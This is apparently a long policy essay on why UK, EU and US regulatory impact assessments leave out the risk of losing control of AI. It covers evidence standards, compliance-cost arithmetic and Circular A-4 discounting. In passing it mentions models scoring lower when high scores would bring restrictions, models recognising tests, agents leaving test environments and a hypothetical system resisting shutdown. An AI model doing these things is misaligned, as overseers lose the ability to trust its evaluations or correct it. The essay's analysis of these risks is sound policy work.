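Butterick's complaint is about journalism, not official attention. The critics could point to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harms that the 2025 edition covered. Its stated reasons are that evidence is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a United Nations panel is considering the broader effects. Even so, loss of control is only one of its eight risk topics. Hung and colleagues also found that US federal documents mention privacy far more often than AI pursuing its own goals. The complaint may fit some expert bodies, but it describes American lawmaking poorly.

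### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the problem of when to regulate an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report takes no position on which mistake is worse. The answer presumably varies between risks, since a government can repeal a bad reporting rule but may be unable to undo a severe loss of control over AI.

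Politicians have cited a lack of evidence to oppose rules on catastrophic risk. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about SB 1047, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced AI models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) includes both statements. We can't tell from these stated reasons whether the same politicians would have accepted weaker evidence if they had been less worried about innovation.

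People also demand strong evidence of present harms. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre, dismissed action on AI discrimination because there was no "massive evidence" of a problem. A high standard of proof can therefore exclude near-term harms as well as distant ones, and which risks it excludes depends partly on who has collected data.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so officials who rely on it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the product but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some effects are also harder to study than others. A language model trained not to insult a group openly may keep subtler biases in the words it associates with that group. A good record can also be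 misleading. Nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting. But it includes only warnings that turned out to be correct, so it cannot show how often early action is wise. A company's motive for demanding more evidence also doesn't affect whether the existing evidence is good enough.

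Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them document their tests. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they regard it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. The duty to report incidents in California's Senate Bill 53 is also a process rule.

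This makes the disagreement narrower than it first appears. Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article by 17 researchers, including Bommasani, but that article reserved its high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". Requiring developers to register a model or report an incident is hardly that kind of policy. The remaining dispute is largely about cost. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registration practically negligible, but they do not estimate it. On Broughel's figures, the paperwork would have to cost $75 million to cause one death.

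Uuk and colleagues partly agree with both sides. They advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, which supports dealing with documented harms first. But they also advise against holding all risks to the same standard of evidence, because a risk with a complicated chain of causes may look poorly supported even when it is just as dangerous.

### Other reasons why officials might leave out loss of control

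Even if regulators are wrong to neglect loss of control, the safety-versus-innovation framing may not be the cause. Another possible explanation is that regulators can only do the job the law gives them. Broughel calls technologies "born captive" if they arise in an already regulated field and "born free" if they do not. Software that diagnoses patients is born captive because health regulators already have powers over medical products and staff who examine them. Other regulators can likewise use existing privacy and discrimination laws. Loss of control belongs to no such field, so an official record compiled by existing agencies would contain little about it even without the safety-versus-innovation framing.

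Officials also lack good tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in use. In one experiment, training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. In tests for loss of control, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions, so regulators cannot be sure what a reassuring result means.

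Better records of harm would only partly help. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Burcu Esmer and N. Bugra Ozel, Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) calls for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Such a system could supply the missing rates for fraud. To cover loss of control, it would have to record near misses, such as agents leaving their test environments, because officials cannot wait for enough disasters to calculate a rate.

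Expert disagreement is another plausible cause, and experts can also disagree about existing studies. Uuk and colleagues estimated how their ratings of eight dangerous properties would change if raters judged the quality of the same 19 studies more strictly or more generously.

| Rating of the evidence | Strict raters | Actual ratings | Generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible | 0 | 0 | 2 |
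| Weakly plausible | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Speculative | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Weakly implausible | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highly implausible | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An official could honestly cite the research as a reason to act or to wait. Strict raters would find only strategic deception even weakly plausible, while generous raters would find all eight properties at least weakly plausible. The ratings differ most for situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested. Strict raters would find it highly implausible, and generous raters weakly plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more definite, finding that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests.

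Finally, governments may not have enough people who understand the technology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research, and major laws take years to pass while capabilities improve from month to month. AI companies also have more capable internal systems than any they have released, so outside researchers may not be studying the most capable ones. Uuk and colleagues add that regulators have to divide limited resources among several risks. Neither work gives staffing figures, so it is hard to say how much a lack of expertise matters.

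None of these causes is entirely separate from the framing. Ministers and legislators set regulators' remits and budgets, and those who fear losing innovation may keep both small. Timing partly helps distinguish the explanations. Privacy law is decades older than the current argument about AI, so the framing cannot explain why privacy regulators started earlier. But governments began setting up specialised AI safety institutes in 2023, when talk of balancing safety against innovation was already common, and it could have influenced what they asked those institutes to study. If remits, tests and staff determine what gets measured, an institute with all three should measure loss of control even in a country whose ministers talk constantly about innovation.

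### Where the two views disagree on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give future people. But the two sides also differ on facts, and evidence could in principle settle most of these:

- **The size of the risk.** People who want loss of control higher on the agenda think it likely enough, given its severity, to affect decisions now. Some of their opponents think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that no meaningful estimate is possible.
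- **Warning time.** If bottlenecks slow AI's effects, officials can watch for harm and respond. If a severe loss of control could happen quickly, waiting for documented cases may mean waiting too long.
- **Laboratory evidence.** The two sides disagree about whether deception and similar behaviour in experiments will carry over to ordinary use.
- **The cost of rules.** Estimates of lost innovation and of deaths caused by lost income vary widely. Supporters of process rules think reporting and testing would cost little, but they have not shown this with figures.
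- **Overlap between remedies.** Measures against present harms may also reduce the risk of losing control, as Tokson, Arbel and Lin argue for red teaming. The less they do so, the more it costs to deal with present harms first.
- **What officials would do with better means.** If regulators with a clear remit, usable tests and enough staff still left out loss of control, the rival causes would explain less of the gap.
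- **The origin of remits and budgets.** If ministers kept these narrow because they feared losing innovation, the framing is part of the explanation after all. If they did so because they doubted the risk, it may not be.

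## What the UK and EU impact assessments counted

The British government published an impact assessment alongside its AI white paper in March 2023. The European Commission had published one with its draft AI Act two years earlier. In both, officials estimated the costs of regulation in money but described most of the benefits in words. British officials mentioned loss of control over AI but made no further use of it, and the Commission left it off its list of problems.

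### Existential risk in the British assessment

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) gives several market failures as reasons to regulate AI. One is externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people who neither make nor use a product. It divides these into the effects of present AI systems, such as manipulated behaviour and greater inequality, and the "existential impacts" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could work in any field requiring human-level intelligence.

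The department described two ways AGI could become an existential risk. Someone could program an AI system to do something devastating, or could give it a beneficial goal that it pursues by a destructive method. Its examples of the second were excessive damage to the environment, excessive use of resources, and a system that resists being turned off, which is loss of control, though the department did not use that term. Officials noted that many experts expect AGI at some point but disagree widely about when, and called it "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate such risks.

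This discussion runs from paragraph 25 to 31 and also covers present harms and AGI's possible benefits. The rest of the 84-page document does not discuss existential risk. The opening summary mentions damage to health, discrimination, and infringements of privacy and individual rights. A later chapter on "current and future harms" covers deepfakes, algorithms that learn to keep prices high, and addiction to social media, but not AGI.

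Social media addiction is a useful comparison because, like the effects of AI companions, it is happening now and is hard to quantify. Officials discussed it at some length without giving a figure. The difficulty of measurement could explain why they put no monetary value on either addiction or existential risk, but not why only addiction reappears in their list of harms that regulation should tackle. They may have prioritised near-term harms, or doubted that AGI would arrive within the ten years their calculations cover.

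They did put a price on something related. The government's preferred option included a central team that would monitor AI risks across the economy and look out for new ones. Officials expected it to need 50 staff at £106,000 each, and added 10% because such estimates tend to be too low:

50 × £106,000 × 1.1 = £5.8 million a year.

The assessment includes the cost of the people who might notice a risk of losing control, but does not estimate the value of noticing it.

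### The ten-year totals

Officials compared doing nothing with three options. Under option 1, existing regulators would follow a set of AI principles voluntarily. Option 2, the preferred one, would legally require those regulators to have regard to the principles and add the central team, but create no new legal duties for businesses. Option 3 would set up an AI regulator with mandatory rules modelled on the EU's draft AI Act and fines for breaking them.

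The totals cover ten years in 2019 prices. Officials discounted later amounts by 3.5% a year, so £100 in ten years counts as about £71 today.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs in money | £203.4m | £387.0m | £7,566.7m |
| Benefits in money | £35.9m | £35.9m | £56.7m |
| Net total | −£167.6m | −£351.1m | −£7,510.1m |
| Reduced AI risks and harms | Low | Medium | High |
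| More informed choice for consumers | Low | Low | High |
| Better and more trustworthy AI systems | Low | Low | High |

The option that officials rated best for consumers has by far the worst total, because none of the three consumer benefits has a monetary value. If the government had judged the options by their totals alone, it would have done nothing.

Most of option 3's cost is compliance. Officials took the cost of making one AI system comply with the EU's draft rules as £36,981 if the system was high-risk and £3,305 if it was not but dealt directly with people. They put 8.1% of businesses in the high-risk group and 39% in the other, which gives an average of

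0.081 × £36,981 + 0.39 × £3,305 = £4,284 a system.

For options 1 and 2 they assumed a tenth of this, about £428. Under option 2 they expected 10% of the 573,059 companies that use AI to respond, at half the normal cost:

573,059 × 10% × 50% × £428 = £12.3 million.

The official figure for 2023 is slightly higher, £12.8 million, because some companies have more than one system. Companies whose main business is AI add another £3.9 million.

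A further £48.4 million of option 2's cost is profit that companies would lose when regulators prohibit their systems. Under option 3 this rises to £483.7 million. Officials counted these lost profits as a cost of regulation but put no monetary value on the harm that the prohibitions would prevent.

Lost innovation is largely missing from the total too. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology wrote that neither theory nor evidence settles whether regulation stimulates or stifles innovation, and it called the net effect of its options unclear. The total compares compliance costs, lost profits and public spending with a small commercial benefit. Officials had no figure for either innovation or safety, which does not fit the simple picture in which they count innovation and ignore safety.

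### How trust became £35.9 million

The only benefit with a money value in the totals is the extra profit that AI companies would make if the public trusted AI more. For options 1 and 2, the main calculation for 2023 is

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million.

The figures mean the following:

- **0.05** is the rise in trust that experts expected from the new rules, on a five-point scale.
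- **40%** is the share of that rise that affects how risky AI seems to buyers. Officials found five sources of perceived risk in the literature and thought regulation relevant to two of them.
- **0.12** is the effect of perceived risk on people's intention to buy, from a study of online shopping.
- **£11,232 million** is the AI sector's revenue, and **10%** is its assumed profit margin.

Officials added £0.1 million because people who trust AI would also share more data, which would make AI companies more productive. The discounted benefit over ten years is £35.9 million.

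The step from intention to sales is the weakest. The first three numbers multiply to 0.0024, which is a very small movement on a survey scale, but officials treated it as a 0.24% increase in revenue. They admitted that the online shopping figure was a poor guide to purchases of AI. When they tried other plausible assumptions, the benefit of option 2 ranged from £4.2 million to £121.6 million.

Even an accurate version of this sum would measure companies' profits and leave out the harm that people avoid. It would assign no value to a rule that made AI much safer without anyone noticing, and full value to one that reassured the public without making AI any safer. Officials applied similar reasoning to disasters, even though lost sales would hardly be the main loss from a risk that may include human extinction. They wrote that without good regulation a "serious negative event" was more likely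 and could lead to boycotts and weaker demand.

The influence of the safety-versus-innovation framing is easiest to see here. Officials wrote that "governments must balance a trade-off between innovation and risk management", and they judged the options against three objectives: economic growth, public trust and Britain's position as a global leader in AI. Reducing risk appears under public trust, as a way to gain trust and so encourage people to use AI. If preventing harm had been a separate objective, officials might have tried harder to estimate its value. That may explain why the totals contain no safety benefit, but it does not explain why officials also dropped AGI from the written discussion.

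### The harm that got a figure

Officials said that many harms from AI are not financial and that researchers have not put a price on them. They made an exception for discrimination in a case study by Frontier Economics, a consultancy. A 2018 study had put the cost of workplace discrimination to the British economy at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of it, and regulation made discriminatory outcomes 10% less likely, the benefit would be

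£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million.

The case study gives this as "roughly £100m". Both percentages are assumptions. The original study was no longer available online, so officials could not say what period the £127 billion covered.

If the £127 million benefit came every year, it would be worth around £1 billion over the ten years after discounting, which would make the totals for options 1 and 2 positive. If it came only once, option 2's total would be about −£224 million. Option 3's total would remain far below zero in either case. Officials left the benefit out of the totals and did not say which option would achieve the 10% reduction.

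They also had prices for individual cases of discrimination. British awards for injury to a victim's feelings range from £900 to £8,600 for minor episodes, and from £25,700 to £42,900 for more serious ones. But they had no reliable count of the discrimination cases that AI causes. For loss of control, they had neither a price per case nor a count.

Frontier Economics chose discrimination because it was the consumer harm that came up most often. Present harms may also gain an advantage when economists study the harms people mention frequently, giving officials figures to use. The next research followed the same pattern. The government was running experiments on how ranking and recommendation algorithms affect online shoppers, to help quantify consumer harms in the final version of the assessment.

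### Guesses about costs and guesses about harm

Officials put figures on other things even when they lacked evidence. They rated their confidence in each assumption red, amber or green, and rated seven red. Four of those seven concern compliance costs: the share of AI companies that would respond, the share of other companies that would, the share of the EU's compliance costs they would bear, and the discount for companies that only use AI. Officials wrote that there was "no evidence to support this estimate" beside each of these four.

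These guesses greatly affect the estimated costs. If businesses under option 2 bore 20% of the EU's costs instead of 10%, the option's estimated compliance cost would double from £201.9 million to £403.8 million. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology described the document as a first version for consultation, acknowledged that some assumptions lacked enough support, and said it had included the figures partly to show how it planned to do the calculation.

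Officials could also have given an illustrative estimate of harm prevented and marked it red, which would have been no less honest than doing so for compliance costs. The difference is probably that compliance costs have an obvious formula. Officials knew roughly how many companies used AI and what an hour of staff time cost, so they had to guess only the remaining terms. Discrimination has a cruder formula, as the case study shows. For loss of control, they would have needed the probability of a disaster, and there was no agreed model for calculating it.

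The likely errors also differ in size. The share of AI companies that respond to a new rule cannot exceed 100%, so a guess of 80% can be too low by at most a quarter. A guess at the yearly probability of losing control of AI could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. An official could therefore accept the first guess and reject the second without being biased against distant risks.

### Why officials chose an option with a negative total

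Option 1's total was £183.5 million better than option 2's. Officials still preferred option 2 because they thought a legal duty would make regulators more likely to act and a central team would help regulators deal with risks outside their existing remits. They rated option 2's reduction in harm as medium and option 1's as low. In effect, they judged that this and other unpriced benefits were worth at least £183.5 million.

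Here officials gave unpriced benefits enough weight to reverse the ranking, which is evidence against a strong version of the view that they ignore whatever they cannot price. They did not give such benefits that much weight for option 3, which they rated high for reducing harm but whose net cost was about £7.2 billion higher than option 2's. They gave other reasons for rejecting option 3, including inflexibility and possible barriers to trade with countries outside the EU. They did not use break-even analysis to estimate how much extra harm it would have to prevent to justify its higher net cost.

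The way the impact assessments handled uncertainty also favoured the cheaper options. They tested how the totals would change if some of their assumptions were wrong.

| Assumption changed | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | −£351m | −£7,510m |
| Fewer businesses respond | −£261m | −£4,354m |
| More businesses respond | −£519m | −£10,537m |
| Each company has twice as many AI systems | −£553m | −£14,174m |
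| 33% of AI systems are high-risk, not 8% | −£786m | −£21,861m |
| Trust creates less extra demand | −£383m | −£7,559m |
| Trust creates more extra demand | −£265m | −£7,379m |

Officials concluded that option 3 might cost much more than expected and that this was a reason to reject it. They also said that uncertainty strengthened the case for a "pro-innovation" approach that would add little to business costs. None of the tests covered the possibility that AI would turn out to be more dangerous than expected, because harm had no central estimate to vary. The missing estimate therefore left harm out of both the total and the discussion of what might go wrong.

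If a third of AI systems were high-risk instead of 8%, regulation would presumably have more harm to prevent. But in the test of high-risk systems, the higher share only makes regulation look worse, because more systems have to comply while the calculated benefit stays the same.

Officials described option 2 as iterative, meaning that the government would watch how the rules worked and legislate if it found gaps. They expected some delay between an unexpected danger appearing and a law to deal with it, and judged this "on balance acceptable". That is reasonable for most of the harms in the assessment. If a recommendation algorithm proves harmful, Parliament can restrict it a year or two later and most people will recover. The argument is much weaker for the department's own example of a system that refuses to be turned off.

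The plans for monitoring were also thin. Officials proposed measuring, among other things, the proportion of citizens who had experienced harm from AI, but they had no data source for this yet. A survey of citizens could eventually show whether discrimination or fraud was getting worse, but it would show nothing about loss of control until after it had happened.

### The European list of problems

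The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) begins by identifying six problems. AI can endanger people's safety and violate their fundamental rights, and authorities lack the powers and resources to enforce existing law against it. Businesses are unsure how the law applies to them, public mistrust slows the adoption of AI, and separate national rules threaten to divide the EU's single market. Loss of control is not among the six, and the Commission did not mention it when explaining them.

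The Commission described several elements of loss of control but did not combine them into one risk. The closest it came was a category called negative side effects. Its example is an industrial robot designed to maximise the rate of work in a workshop, which might damage property or hurt people in situations its designers had not foreseen. This resembles the British case of an AI system that pursues a beneficial goal by a destructive method, but the damage is confined to the workshop. The Commission also listed autonomous and unpredictable behaviour among the features that make AI hard to regulate, and wrote that even the most advanced experts have a limited ability to monitor some systems.

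A lack of figures cannot be the whole reason, since the Commission evidently did not need a number to list a harm as a problem. It acknowledged that the size of the risks to fundamental rights was difficult to quantify, but still spent several pages describing them. It discussed toys and digital assistants that might manipulate children, and surveillance that might discourage people from protesting. These harms are near-term and very hard to count.

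The safety-versus-innovation framing does not explain the omission well either. If trade-off language were the main reason for leaving out loss of control, the British assessment would be more likely to omit it, since it states the trade-off outright, yet it names existential risk. The Commission mostly presented safety as good for innovation. It argued that mistrust would make companies hesitate to offer new services and that clear rules would attract investment, and it cited 14 member states that wanted trustworthy AI to go "hand in hand with innovation". Two documents are too few to settle the matter, and the British one was written two years later, after AI had advanced considerably.

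The European Commission's view of the technology is a more promising explanation. According to a footnote, most AI systems were still rule-based, carrying out instructions written by programmers. When the Commission considered how the problems would develop, it expected AI to spread into more situations and sectors but did not discuss systems becoming much more capable. Officials who expected more of the same technology had little reason to worry about losing control of it.

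The EU's legal powers also influenced what its assessment counted. The Commission relied mainly on a treaty article that allows the EU to harmonise national laws to improve the single market, and the AI Act's stated general objective was the proper functioning of that market. Problems such as legal uncertainty and conflicting national rules fit this objective easily. The Commission could have included a danger to humanity as a whole, but nothing in the objective prompted officials to look for one. Kolt makes a similar point about product safety law.

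### Costs in euros, safety in words

The Commission estimated that, for an average AI system, meeting the rules on data would cost €2,763, documentation €4,390 and providing information €3,627, for a total of €10,780. It reduced this to between €6,000 and €7,000 because companies would do some of the work anyway. It treated the reduced figure as roughly 4% to 5% of the €170,000 it assumed an average system costs to develop.

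It then applied that percentage to an upper estimate of €65 billion for AI investment in the EU in 2025:

€65 billion × 4% to 5% = about €3 billion.

This would be the yearly cost if every AI system had to comply. The Commission's preferred option covered only high-risk systems, which it expected to be 5% to 15% of the total. That reduced the cost to between €100 million and €500 million. Having outside bodies check some of the systems would add about €100 million.

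Two further costs are missing from these totals. The Commission put the cost of making a system accurate and robust at €10,733, but assumed that any competent company would already pay for this. Human oversight would cost €7,764 a year, which the Commission left out because it falls on the companies that use AI rather than those that supply it. The totals also leave out the benefit of human oversight, the requirement most obviously connected with keeping control of an AI system.

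The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) contains no comparable calculation for safety. It gives compliance and checking costs in euros or as percentages of investment, but describes the benefits only in words: citizens would face lower risks to their safety and rights, AI suppliers would have legal certainty, and companies using AI would have more trusting customers.

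The full assessment does include monetary figures for some large benefits, but these benefits are economic. The Commission cited a European Parliament study which found that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to the economy and create 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national rules. It also cited a McKinsey estimate that AI could add €2.7 trillion to European output by then.

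British officials made a similar estimate but left it out of their totals. They suggested that clearer regulation might increase business spending on AI by £2 billion to £4 billion a year by 2025, assuming it would close 10% to 20% of the £20 billion gap between a central and an optimistic forecast. In both documents, the largest monetary benefits of regulation come from helping the AI industry grow.

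This complicates the argument that the framing counts against regulation. A government that wants innovation can produce large figures in favour of rules if they encourage people to use AI. It has no such figures for rules that protect people without encouraging use. A requirement to test for loss of control might be one of these, since most customers choosing a chatbot probably won't ask whether the developer has done the test.

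### Two official prices for the same rules

The cost estimates are less solid than their precision suggests. Option 3 in the British assessment copied the EU's draft rules, and British officials took many of their assumptions from the study that supported the Commission's assessment. Yet they estimated that the rules would cost businesses in Britain alone £561.6 million in 2023, or about €640 million at the exchange rate they used. The Commission's highest estimate for the whole EU in 2025, including outside checks, was about €600 million.

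Much of the gap comes from choices about what to include. British officials put the cost of a high-risk system at £36,981, or about €42,000, roughly six times the Commission's figure. Their version includes human oversight, robustness and the cost of proving compliance. Adding those items to the Commission's €10,780, without any reduction for work that companies do anyway, gives

€10,780 + €10,733 + €7,764 + (€3,000 to €7,500) = about €32,000 to €37,000,

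where the last item is an outside body's review of the documents. British officials also used British wages, which may account for some of what remains.

The British calculation also covered more systems than the Commission's. It included high-risk systems and added a cost of £3,305 for each of the many systems that deal directly with people. The Commission described the duties on these systems as minimal and left their cost out of its total. The British calculation starts from the number of companies using AI and repeats the cost every year, while the Commission's starts from investment in new systems.

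Neither approach is obviously wrong. The Commission may have been too optimistic about what companies already do, and the British officials may have counted the cost of work that businesses would have done without a law. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology also quoted a third range for the cost of the EU's rules, €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025, in the paragraph about balancing innovation against risk. That paragraph described the EU's expected benefits only in words.

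These estimates of the AI Act's costs vary several-fold depending on which official calculated them, so a reader who saw only one might mistake it for a fact about the Act. People who argue that the framing steers regulators usually contrast firm costs with vague benefits, but these costs are uncertain too.

All these estimates also concern the April 2021 draft, which sorted AI systems mainly by their use. British officials pointed out in 2023 that the Commission had proposed the law before ChatGPT came out, and argued that the Act was poorly suited to such systems. The EU later added duties for developers of general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice now tells them to assess loss of control. The 2021 assessment had not listed that risk as a problem, and the €100 million to €500 million estimate does not include the cost of assessing it.

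## What US rules on regulatory analysis require, and how they were applied to AI

The US government changed its instructions for assessing new rules in 2023 and changed them back in 2025. The 2023 version was more favourable to rules against catastrophes. If the method of analysis keeps loss of control out of official totals, the analysis of a federal AI rule might have been different under that version. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on advanced AI while the 2023 version was in force, but put no money value on any benefit.

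### Which federal rules need a full analysis

Since 1981, presidents have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, an agency sends every "significant" rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), each rule needs the office's approval after a review of its cost-benefit analysis.

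The agency must conclude that a rule's benefits "justify" its costs. President Reagan's earlier order required benefits to exceed costs, a stricter test. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023), a post on an effective altruism forum, suggests that Clinton's wording was meant to leave room for benefits that can't be priced. Its author thinks agencies usually want the priced benefits to exceed the costs anyway, because such a rule is more likely to pass review and survive a court challenge.

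The order requires the full analysis, with figures wherever possible, mainly for rules with a large effect on the economy. The threshold was $100 million a year until President Biden raised it to $200 million in 2023. A smaller rule can still count as significant because it raises a new policy question, but it needs less analysis.

This threshold can let agencies skip the full analysis for low-cost rules against catastrophes. If nobody has put a dollar value on the disaster a rule might prevent, the rule's effects look too small to require it. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, asked the government to require full analysis of any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk, whatever the rule's cost.

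Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, notes that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates and that some give no figures for benefits at all. Possible reasons include a lack of data or time, disagreement with the requirements, and fear of undermining a policy the administration wants, though Robinson says it is unclear how much each contributes. Gaps in benefit figures are therefore a general feature of American rule-making, and a gap in the analysis of an AI rule is weak evidence of anything specific to AI.

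### Circular A-4 in 2003 and 2023

The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget first issued in 2003. Agencies must express costs and benefits in money where they can and describe the rest. If the effects without a monetary value are likely to matter, agencies should use break-even analysis. For a rule with yearly effects above $1 billion, they must also analyse uncertainty formally by estimating a range of outcomes and the probability of each.

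That last requirement is difficult to apply to a rule against loss of control. If an agency put a dollar value on a catastrophe, the rule's estimated effects could easily exceed $1 billion, and the agency would then need probabilities that experts can't agree on.

The 2003 Circular has no separate guidance on catastrophes. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, proposed adding some. He wrote that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of reducing the harm from pandemics, preventing bioterrorist attacks, or regulating misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Since the calculations were also missing for pandemics and bioterrorism, talk of AI innovation is unlikely to fully explain why they were missing for AI.

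The Office of Management and Budget published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023 and received 4,492 comments. Robinson reports that only 185 of them were both unique and substantive. The office issued the final version that November. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, so it governed them for less than a year before its withdrawal.

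| | 2003 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2%, falling in the distant future |
| Harm to people abroad | Reported separately | In the main total in some cases |
| Attitude to risk | Neutral by default | Averse |
| Later generations | Optional extra test with a lower rate | Analysis long enough to cover all important effects |
| Important unpriced effects | Described, with break-even analysis | Also summarised in a prominent table |

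**Discount rates.** Discounting makes a later loss count for less:

value today = future loss ÷ (1 + rate)^years.

A loss of $1 billion would therefore count as follows.

| When the loss happens | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $508m | $744m | $820m |
| In 50 years | $34m | $228m | $372m |

The lower rate matters a great deal for slow harms such as climate change, but less for a loss of control that might happen within ten years. Moving from 3% to 2% raises the value of preventing that loss by only about 10%. For very distant effects, the 2023 rate fell further, to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172, according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

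**Harm abroad.** Under the 2003 version, agencies were to focus on "citizens and residents of the United States" and report effects elsewhere separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). Under the 2023 version, they could include people abroad in the main total in some circumstances, normally with a separate US figure. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so including people abroad could increase the number of deaths in the total by a factor of about 25.

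**Attitude to risk.** An agency that is neutral towards risk treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $1. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a ruinous one, because a dollar is worth more to them when they have few left. The 2023 version reflected this with a figure of 1.4, the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Under the standard formula, someone whose income halves values a dollar about 2.6 times as much as before (2^1.4).

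Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone loses 90% of their income. A risk-neutral agency values this threat at 0.9% of income (0.01 × 0.9). With the figure of 1.4, the certain income that people would find equally good is

(0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1^−0.4)^−2.5 = 0.963,

where 1 is normal income. People would thus give up 3.7% of their income to remove the threat, about four times the risk-neutral amount. For a 1% chance of losing only a tenth of their income, the two methods give almost the same answer, 0.11% against 0.10%. The change therefore mainly helps rules against extreme losses, and it would do so even if the loss were close at hand.

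**Later generations and catastrophes.** Under the 2003 Circular, an agency may run an extra calculation with a lower discount rate if a rule has important effects on later generations. The April 2023 draft went further, with a footnote that encouraged analysts to consider whether a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. The draft also recommended break-even analysis where an agency could estimate the damage from a catastrophe but not how much a rule would change its probability.

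LawAI, where Winter and colleagues worked on their comment, welcomed the footnote but thought it too weak. The draft told agencies to cover important effects "likely to result from regulation". An analyst could read "likely" as excluding a disaster that will probably never happen, even if the rule is certain to make it less probable. LawAI asked for wording that clearly included very unlikely catastrophes, a minimum period for every analysis, and a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm.

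Some economists objected to parts of the revision for reasons unrelated to AI or innovation. Cordes, one of eight official reviewers of the draft, writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that its proposed discount rate of 1.7% was falsely precise and based on years when policy had kept interest rates unusually low. He suggested a default nearer 3%, with higher and lower alternatives. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) accepts some of the revisions but argues that others would have obscured how rules affect people's welfare. Someone could therefore prefer the 2003 version without wanting agencies to neglect catastrophes.

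### A small cut in a catastrophic risk under each version

An invented rule makes AI developers spend $50 million a year on safety testing. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI causes a disaster killing 10 million people around the world, and the rule cuts that chance by a tenth. The expected number of lives saved each year is

0.0001 × 0.1 × 10,000,000 = 100.

If the agency values preventing a death at a round $10 million, the yearly benefit is $1 billion, twenty times the cost. An agency that counted benefits worldwide, as the 2023 version sometimes allowed, would find the rule worthwhile.

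Under the 2003 version, the main total covers only Americans. If they made up 4% of the dead, the rule would save four American lives a year, worth $40 million, and its costs would exceed its benefits by $10 million. The other 96 lives would appear on a separate line, where the White House could still take them into account. If Americans made up 5% of the dead instead of 4%, which is plausible for a disaster that began in the United States, the benefits would equal the costs.

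The two versions can therefore lead to opposite answers, but only if someone is willing to state the 1 in 10,000 figure. Neither version provides that figure or a method for finding it. Without it, an analysis under either version can only describe the rule's main benefit in words, although the 2023 version would have displayed that description more prominently.

Agencies have some legal freedom to ignore such risks. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has, in some circumstances, let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* predicted that reviewers would reject probabilities for man-made catastrophes as too speculative, and recommended break-even analysis for that reason.

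### The return to the 2003 version and the ten-for-one order

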